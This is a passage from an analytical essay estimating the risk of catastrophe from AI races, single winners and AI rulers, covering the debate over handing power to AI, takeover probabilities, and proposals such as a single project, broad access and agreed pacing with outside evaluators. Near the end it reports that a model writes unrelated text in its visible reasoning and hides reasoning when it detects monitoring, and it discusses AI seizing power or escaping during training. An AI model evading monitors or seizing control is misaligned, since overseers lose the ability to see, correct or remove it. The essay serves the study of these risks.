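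Davidson also compares how much good the future would contain, which is different from r. A gentle AI that nobody could ever remove might score very well on his measure and still be a catastrophe as defined here. People also have some chance of regaining their say when a human ruler dies, but an AI does not have to die. Someone could therefore agree with Davidson and still give an AI usurper a higher r than a human one.

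### The dispute over handing over power

An AI system would not need to seize power if people gave it away. In a lecture at Harvard in October 2026, Dean Ball of OpenAI described what he calls the silent consensus, an often unspoken expectation in the AI industry that humans will cease to be in charge. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay adapted from a lecture in the same series, describes the same competitive pressure on company owners to give up control that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Ball allows that people might benefit greatly if the machines held them in high regard, but they might also become irrelevant.

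Some people expect AI to be in charge without wanting it to be. Wisdom of Crowds' *Remainder Humanism* quotes Elon Musk as saying that in the long term AI will be in charge, "not humans", but he has founded a company to help people keep up. Ball told Axios that this view is extremely common in AI safety circles, and that only some of those who hold it think that outcome is good.

On 25 November Axios reported that the view was common inside Anthropic. Accounts of the Axios article differ on how strong this view is. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* quotes it as saying that humanity should surrender "some decision-making power" to superintelligent AI. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* says Axios reported a consensus among some employees that humans will and should hand over authority. According to CIOL's *Dario Amodei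 Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines*, the employees believe only that humanity may eventually need to hand over certain decisions. Axios based its claim on unnamed sources and also mentioned an old company slide that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied the same day in a post that NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* prints in full. He called it absurd to suggest he wants people to surrender their free will, and said that handing government to AI is a terrible idea. He wrote that defenders of autocracy have claimed for millennia that it makes faster and better decisions than democracy. He doubts this, but thinks people should reject autocracy even if it were true, because legitimacy and self-determination matter more than efficiency. He applies the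 same argument "word for word" to government by AI.

Amodei separates governing from particular tasks, such as designing a drug or writing software. He is willing to let AI do more of these tasks, within limits. For example, Anthropic doesn't expect it to be safe for its model Claude to build one frontier model after another without meaningful human supervision.

In his newsletter, thezvi, Mowshowitz compared the reply with Amodei's earlier public statements and found it consistent with them. The closest he found to a contrary statement was a slide from a 2023 presentation, which was not Amodei speaking. So the charge against Amodei himself looks weak. But neither the post nor the company's statement that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight settles what Amodei's employees believe.

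*Obsolete* objects that nobody voted to build this technology, so the democratic choice Amodei offers comes after the most important decision. His distinction between performing tasks and governing could also be hard to maintain. An AI that drafts the budget, estimates the effects of every law and advises each minister is performing tasks, but a government that always follows its advice has handed over most of its power.

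In the same newsletter post, Mowshowitz argues that the whole industry has this problem. He thinks most AI leaders don't want a handover but have nothing better to offer. Apart from not building superintelligence, every alternative he knows of is either worse or too unstable to last.

Mowshowitz discusses in detail an alternative from the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who wants people to stay in control by using AI to monitor AI. Barak would keep aligned systems far enough ahead that misaligned ones never become strong enough to endanger the world. He concedes that the current path leads to a loss of control. Mowshowitz points out that the plan needs a limit on the speed of progress, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

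Ball's remedies carry a different risk, rule by a small group. According to The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, a hostile review of his lecture, he suggested restricting knowledge about AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalising the industry. That would keep humans in charge by concentrating power in a small number of them.

Mowshowitz hasn't proved that every alternative is unstable. Rival states have lived with one another's nuclear weapons for 77 years under arrangements that looked unstable from the start. But unlike nuclear weapons, AI could take over the work of the people guarding it, so anyone proposing a plan for human control has to explain why people would keep doing that work themselves when their rivals hand it to AI.

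### Whether kind rule that nobody can revoke is a catastrophe

Imagine that an AI has ended war and poverty, listens to everyone and governs better than any parliament. People put it in power by a fair vote, but they can't remove it.

This is a catastrophe by the definition used here, and Amodei's argument supports that answer. Christiano also says that a takeover would end human self-determination even if everybody survived. People today probably have moral blind spots, and in practice a ruler that nobody can replace might preserve them. People in the year 1026, for example, might have sincerely asked for a ruler that enforced their religion forever. The voters also chose for their descendants, who never agreed to it.

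One argument for the opposite answer is that most people have little say in government now. One vote among 100 million almost never decides an election, and billions of people live under governments they can't vote out. Under the AI, people would be safe and free to choose their work, friends and religion. Someone who values that safety and freedom more than a tiny share of political power could reasonably call the change an improvement. And voters already limit what later voters can change. Germany's constitution, for example, forbids any amendment that would weaken its protection of human dignity.

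That example has a limit, because Germans could still adopt an entirely new constitution. The answer also depends on what the AI does when people disagree with it. People would have no say if it only listened to them, but they would keep a large say if it carried out their collective decisions on everything except its own removal, and that case would be close to the border of the definition. An AI that was confident of its own goodness could offer a vote on its removal every twenty years, so its refusal to do so would be some reason to doubt it.

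### An estimate of r for an AI ruler

The table uses the same method as the one for human rulers, and its inputs are again illustrative.

| How the AI came to rule | Nearly everyone loses their say | They never regain it | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| It seized power | 95 per cent | 95 per cent | 90 per cent |
| People gave it power and can't take it back | 100 per cent | 100 per cent | 100 per cent |
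| People gave it power and kept the right to take it back | 40 per cent | 75 per cent | 30 per cent |

The middle row follows from the definition. Readers who don't count kind rule as a catastrophe should replace it with the chance that the rule turns out badly, which might be 40 per cent. In the last row, the danger is that people keep the right but become unable or unwilling to use it. After fifty years, nobody might remember how to govern without the AI, or the AI might have become so persuasive that no majority ever voted against it. Regular practice would help, such as governing one region or one ministry without the AI for a year at a time.

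The chance of an AI takeover also raises r for human winners. The earlier figure of 46 per cent for a human who wins the race assumed that the winner's AI stayed obedient. If that AI has a 10 per cent chance of seizing power, r rises to about 50 per cent, and if it has a 50 per cent chance, r rises to 68 per cent. An elected world authority would have no rival to beat, so it could spend years on testing. If testing kept the chance of a takeover to 5 per cent, the authority's r would be about 14 per cent instead of 10.

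## Combine the estimates and test three proposals

With estimates of c, h and r, we can now use the formula for the chance that a race leads to catastrophe within T years:

c × r + (1 − c) × [1 − (1 − h)^T].

The table shows the two terms separately for two races over 50 years, both with r at 40 per cent. These inputs, like all those below, are illustrative.

| Race | c | h | Danger from a winner | Danger from a balance | Total |
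|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 60 per cent | 1 per cent | 24 per cent | 16 per cent | 40 per cent |
| Calm | 20 per cent | 0.2 per cent | 8 per cent | 8 per cent | 16 per cent |

If governments could deliberately build a singleton with a 30 per cent chance of catastrophe, it would be safer than the tense race but nearly twice as dangerous as the calm one.

Making a single winner less likely doesn't always help. If c in the tense race falls from 60 to 20 per cent and nothing else changes, the total stays at 40 per cent, because fifty years of that balance are as dangerous as a winner. Keeping c at 60 per cent and lowering h to 0.2 per cent reduces the total to 28 per cent.

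The formula leaves out harm done before a winner emerges or a balance forms, such as a world war started by a preventive attack on a laboratory. A 5 per cent chance of catastrophe in that period would raise the two totals to 43 and 20 per cent. The calm race's total would also rise, from 16 to 26 per cent, if its balance had a 1 per cent chance each year of producing a late winner.

### When a yearly risk overtakes a single gamble

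A yearly risk h adds up to a one-time risk r after

T = ln(1 − r) / ln(1 − h) years.

With r at 30 per cent and h at 1 per cent, the break-even time is about 35 years. The table gives it for other values. The 14 per cent is the earlier figure for a carefully tested world authority, and the 67 per cent is the one for a small group that seized power.

| Risk of the singleton | h = 0.2 per cent | h = 1 per cent | h = 3 per cent |
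|---|---|---|---|
| 14 per cent | 75 years | 15 years | 5 years |
| 30 per cent | 178 years | 35 years | 12 years |
| 67 per cent | 554 years | 110 years | 36 years |

These times apply to a balance that already exists. A race can reach 30 per cent sooner, because it may produce a winner at the start; the tense race takes about 16 years.

People can also delay building an authority. Suppose they live with a 1 per cent yearly risk for ten years and use the time to design an authority with a 14 per cent risk instead of a 30 per cent one. Their total risk is then about 22 per cent, which is lower than the 30 per cent from building the riskier authority immediately. The advantage disappears if the design work takes more than about 20 years, or if a ruler takes over in the meantime and never gives people the choice.

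### Which input matters most

The earlier estimates of war, attacks by small groups and rogue AIs, and gradual loss of control add up to an h between about 0.25 and 3.2 per cent. To show how much this range matters, the table starts from a middle case and changes one input at a time. The middle case has c at 40 per cent, h at 0.5 per cent, r at 40 per cent and T at 50 years, which gives a total risk of 29 per cent.

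| Input | Range | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| h | 0.25 to 3.2 per cent | 23 to 64 per cent |
| r | 25 to 90 per cent | 23 to 49 per cent |
| T | 10 to 100 years | 19 to 40 per cent |
| c | 10 to 60 per cent | 24 to 33 per cent |

The yearly risk affects the result most, mainly because we know so little about it. The chance of a single winner, c, affects it least, because c determines which of two dangers people face, and in the middle case those dangers are fairly similar. But c matters much more if you expect an AI to win and rule badly. With r at 90 per cent, raising c from 10 to 60 per cent raises the total from 29 to 63 per cent.

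### How the comparison goes wrong

Comparisons between a race and a world government are fairer if they assume equally competent governments in both. Governments able to negotiate a decent world authority could probably also agree on inspections and pay for defences against pandemics, which would lower h. Governments too hostile or careless to do that would probably build a bad authority. A supporter of world government who compares a carefully tested authority, at 14 per cent, with the tense race, at 40, is comparing the best version of one future with a bad version of the other. So is an opponent who compares the calm race, at 16 per cent, with a dictator who seized power, at 67.

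Treating h as constant is another common error. Suppose it is 3 per cent a year for ten tense years and 0.2 per cent a year after that. Over fifty years the risk from the balance is 32 per cent, the same as from a constant 0.76 per cent a year. But the constant rate would put the risk in the first decade at 7 per cent, when it is really 26. It would also put the risk over the next fifty years at 32 per cent, when it is really less than 10. People who got through the tense decade would therefore have little reason to accept a 30 per cent risk to end the balance.

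If a constant h is equally likely to be 0.2 or 1.8 per cent, its average is 1 per cent, but the fifty-year risk is 35 per cent rather than the 39 per cent that a certain 1 per cent would give. Each year without the event is some evidence for the lower value.

A race rewards speed and secrecy, and people also forget that this affects who wins. They may estimate r for a singleton run by the United Nations and apply it to whoever comes first. Even 40 per cent may be too low. The earlier estimate for a human winner was 46 per cent, rising to 68 per cent if the winner's AI had an even chance of seizing power. With r at 68 per cent, the risk is 57 per cent in the tense race and 21 per cent in the calm one.

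The inputs also tend to move together. Very fast progress makes a single winner more likely and gives that winner less time to make its AI safe. If progress is equally likely to be explosive (c = 90 per cent, r = 70 per cent) or gradual (c = 10 per cent, r = 30 per cent), multiplying the average c by the average r gives a 25 per cent danger from a winner, but the true figure is 33 per cent. Anyone unsure about the speed of progress should therefore calculate each case separately and average the results.

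### What polls can tell us

In June 2026, Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum how far they agreed with various claims about alignment (*Community Polls on Alignment Controversies*, 2026). They wanted to know where opinion was divided so that their group, CaML, could plan its work. One claim was that "Multipolar worlds will compete away >90% of net value that would otherwise be preserved".

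Respondents chose whether to answer, so even a lopsided result would be weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think. The wording is a bigger problem. In the discussion under *Robust alignment requires alignment-relevant intervention during pretraining*, the organisers explained that full agreement was supposed to mean a 100 per cent expected probability. They conceded that the scale doesn't work for futures full of suffering, since a future can be worse than one with no value.

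The question also concerns lost value rather than catastrophe as defined here. Rivalry could waste most of the world's resources while people remained in charge of their own affairs, so someone could fully agree with the claim and still fear a single ruler more.

One respondent expected fierce competition in the short term, followed by either a dominant winner or more cooperation. They averaged the two periods and slightly disagreed. That is a sensible view, but a single answer on a scale can't express it. A more useful poll would ask separately how likely a single winner is, how dangerous each year of balance would be, and how dangerous each kind of winner would be.

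### Three proposals from the same starting point

A proposal can lower one input and raise another, so it helps to write down all three inputs before and after. The table starts from the middle case, with T at 50 years, and shows one version of each proposal that works and one that goes wrong.

| Proposal | c | h | r | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle case, no proposal | 40 per cent | 0.5 per cent | 40 per cent | 29 per cent |
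| One project, control stays divided | 70 per cent | 0.4 per cent | 25 per cent | 23 per cent |
| One project, a few people capture it | 70 per cent | 0.4 per cent | 60 per cent | 47 per cent |
| Broad access, defences come first | 20 per cent | 0.25 per cent | 40 per cent | 17 per cent |
| Broad access, defences never catch up | 20 per cent | 1.5 per cent | 40 per cent | 50 per cent |
| Pacing, all serious rivals take part | 40 per cent | 0.4 per cent | 25 per cent | 21 per cent |
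| Pacing, only the careful slow down | 50 per cent | 0.5 per cent | 50 per cent | 36 per cent |

The table is more useful for finding out what each proposal depends on than for ranking the totals, because a slightly different guess would change their order.

### One project under divided control

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers merging the leading Western developers into a single project. It tentatively concludes that a merger would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power, but describes the overall effect as very unclear.

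Merging would stop Western companies from racing one another, although teams inside the project might still compete. It would also end some useful competition, because rivals look for faults in one another's systems and publish safety research to appear responsible. A project without rivals has less reason to do either.

A single project could ease the race with China or intensify it. Pooling the West's chips might give the United States a longer lead, which it could use to pause at the most dangerous stage. But China might merge its own projects, try harder to steal the American model, or blockade Taiwan. American leaders who had created the project to beat China would also find it politically difficult to stop. The project might be more or less secure than several separate ones, because it would have fewer systems to protect but be a more tempting target.

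The effect on power is clearer. A single project would work closely with the US government, and few people outside the project would have the skill to notice a hidden loyalty in its models. It would also have no commercial need to sell its best systems, so everyone else would fall further behind. Forethought's argument therefore mostly concerns r and c.

Divided control is meant to keep r low anyway. Forethought suggests that the project could do only the initial training and safety testing, then share models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. But Forethought also asks what would make a very powerful project respect such limits. A company in a competitive market must sell its products to survive, whereas a government could change the single project's rules.

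A project shared between governments might divide control more firmly. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) collects unfinished work on this idea, which Forethought doesn't currently plan to continue. On a Forethought podcast, Rose Hadshar discusses the "Intelsat model", which would treat AGI as commercial infrastructure rather than a weapon. The United States and its partners founded Intelsat in 1964 as a consortium to run communications satellites. The United States held most of the votes at first but needed some support from other members for important decisions.

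Suppose five governments each hold a key to the project's most powerful model, and any four can use it. If each has an independent 20 per cent chance of wanting to abuse it, the chance that four or more do is about 0.7 per cent. If each has a 90 per cent chance of approving a justified emergency use, at least four will approve 92 per cent of the time. Requiring all five would cut that to 59 per cent. The weak point is physical control of the data centres, because a country that could send soldiers into the building and run the model without the other keys would have more control than its one key was meant to give it.

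In the example in the table, one project is safer than the middle case only if r stays below about 34 per cent. If r is 25 per cent while control remains divided and 60 per cent if a few people capture the project, meeting that limit requires at least a three-in-four chance that control stays divided. Forethought has not seen a plan that looks nearly robust enough. It also puts the chance of disaster from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, which is lower than many others would put it, and says a higher figure could change its conclusion. Someone who shares Christiano's fears would have more reason to accept a project that ended the domestic race.

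Forethought also rejects the idea that one project is bound to win in the end. For instance, if selling AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to train, two companies can split the market and both make a profit. Governments could stop a leader from pulling away by making it sell rivals any model that took a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. Effective computing power counts better algorithms as well as more chips.

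At the recent pace of progress, a tenfold gap equals a lead of about eleven months. If progress became explosive, the leader could open up that gap in days. The rule would still limit the gap to tenfold, whereas a rule that allowed the leader a fixed number of months would not. The drawback is that every sale gives more people access to a powerful model, so lowering c this way may raise h.

### Broad access with defensive technology

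The second proposal accepts that rise in h and tries to offset it with better defences, which Buterin calls defensive acceleration. Wide access should lower c because many groups would stay close to the leader. It might also lower r a little, since a would-be ruler would face a population with capable AI of its own, but the table leaves r unchanged.

*Multipolar AI is Underrated* adds that a deceptive AI might fool a single project more easily, because one organisation has fewer people testing its AI than a whole industry does. The essay lists seven dangers of centralised AI and four of decentralised AI, and suggests that many powers may be the lesser evil "just going by their risks". But the longer list isn't necessarily worse, because a single engineered pandemic could do more harm than several kinds of institutional decay.

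The essay's more practical suggestion is to spread specialised tools instead of general agents. A research assistant that is superhuman in neuroscience but can't run a company gives scientists most of what they want and is less useful to an attacker than a general agent. Many such tools could work together under human direction. But someone could connect them to a program that directs them instead, and competition would reward doing so. Another of its suggestions is that intelligence agencies should tell software makers about the security flaws the agencies have been keeping for their own use. This would help defenders without giving anyone a new model.

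With c at 20 per cent, the total is lower than in the middle case only if h stays below about 0.6 per cent. In the earlier illustration, biological attacks added one percentage point a year when many people could carry them out and defences were weak, so this threat alone could cancel the benefit.

How soon the defences are in place matters as much as their final quality. Suppose h is 1.5 per cent until then and 0.3 per cent afterwards. If this takes five years, the total over fifty years is 23 per cent. If it takes fifteen, the total is 31 per cent, slightly worse than the middle case. Governments could therefore release abilities field by field. They could start with software, where defenders can respond fastest, and hold back detailed help with pathogens until defences are ready.

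### Agreed pacing with outside evaluators

The third proposal keeps several developers but makes them all slow down. Developers had discussed similar ideas before. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes a scheme in which a developer whose model failed a test for dangerous capabilities would pause, and the others would pause related work until everyone had adequate precautions.

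Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gave the idea new prominence in September. He proposed that every leading developer give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, and that their governments then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger, because today's models are finally capable enough for researchers to learn from them what goes wrong.

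Pacing would mainly lower r by giving the eventual winner more time to align their AI. It should also lower the part of h that comes from careless development. Its effect on c depends on who slows down. If only the leader does, its lead shrinks, but a less careful rival may overtake it and win.

Amodei's competitors were friendlier to the idea than the governments were. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk also endorsed pacing, but doubted that research would slow and suggested that companies could withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about an AI that escapes during training. President Trump said that only China would gain from a slowdown, according to Hindustan Times. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*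 recounts that the Chinese side dismissed the idea as a "Cold War playbook".

Outside evaluators have started work, but with less access than the companies first promised. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware and office space at Anthropic. They can't see customer data or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question. Other evaluators get less access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the firms they assess, but it still chooses its own evaluators.

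OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce on 16 November. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone not on an approved list. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen their access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is glad the programme exists but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise.

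The approved list could matter a lot. In the earlier example of a plot, 200 people each had a 2 per cent chance of revealing it, so at least one of them would almost certainly do so. If evaluators looking for a broken safety rule can talk to only 20 people who know about it, and each has the same 2 per cent chance of revealing it, the evaluators have only a 33 per cent chance of hearing about it.

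Even complete access may not reveal what a model intends. Evaluators often read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but Hindustan Times reports that GPT-6 Astra can write unrelated text there while it solves a problem, and that it hides more of its reasoning when it detects that it is being monitored.

Developers who want to limit their speed also need a way to measure it. In November, OpenAI published perplexity figures and proposed perplexity as a common measure. It measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, scored about the same. Nearly all the progress between them came from later stages of training, so a speed limit based on perplexity alone would have missed it.

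On 30 November, Amodei (2026) called for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that it would let regulators block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. For an initial 60 to 90 days, developers couldn't use a model much more capable than its predecessors to help build the next ones, except in safety work. Amodei also wants an agency to set capability levels that developers may not pass without matching safety improvements, but he proposes no figures. Anthropic has meanwhile delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

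A fixed waiting period has the advantage of slowing fast progress most. A 60-day wait makes a new generation take 1.5 times as long if it would otherwise take four months, and almost ten times as long if it would otherwise take a week. Over six generations, waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, roughly the extra time that Amodei hopes for. These delays are upper limits, because a laboratory could continue its research with the previous model while it waited.

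For now, Anthropic has promised to wait only 14 days, as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this hopelessly inadequate. On his optimistic assumption that six more generations separate the start of recursive self-improvement from the most dangerous abilities, the waits would add at most 84 days.

Häggström wants developers to stop rather than slow down, and some politicians agree. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence. Amodei considers a pause both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get there first. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant country.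 His answer would show how much of his objection is about rivals and how much is about giving up the benefits of AI. Mowshowitz also worries that a company could satisfy the letter of the proposed law by writing reports for the regulator while doing something else.

Amodei's plan also has to work against rivals outside the agreement. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his condition that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. A Chinese laboratory nine months behind that never slowed down would overtake American ones that waited an extra year. To prevent this, Amodei hopes to lengthen the lag by limiting China's access to chips and protecting American models from theft and copying. Alternatively, China could slow down too, but each side would then need to check what the other was training. Hindustan Times mentions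 a proposal to sell every AI training chip with a second device that monitors its use. Manufacturers would need years to replace the chips already in use, and a country that wanted to cheat would have a reason to hide its old ones.
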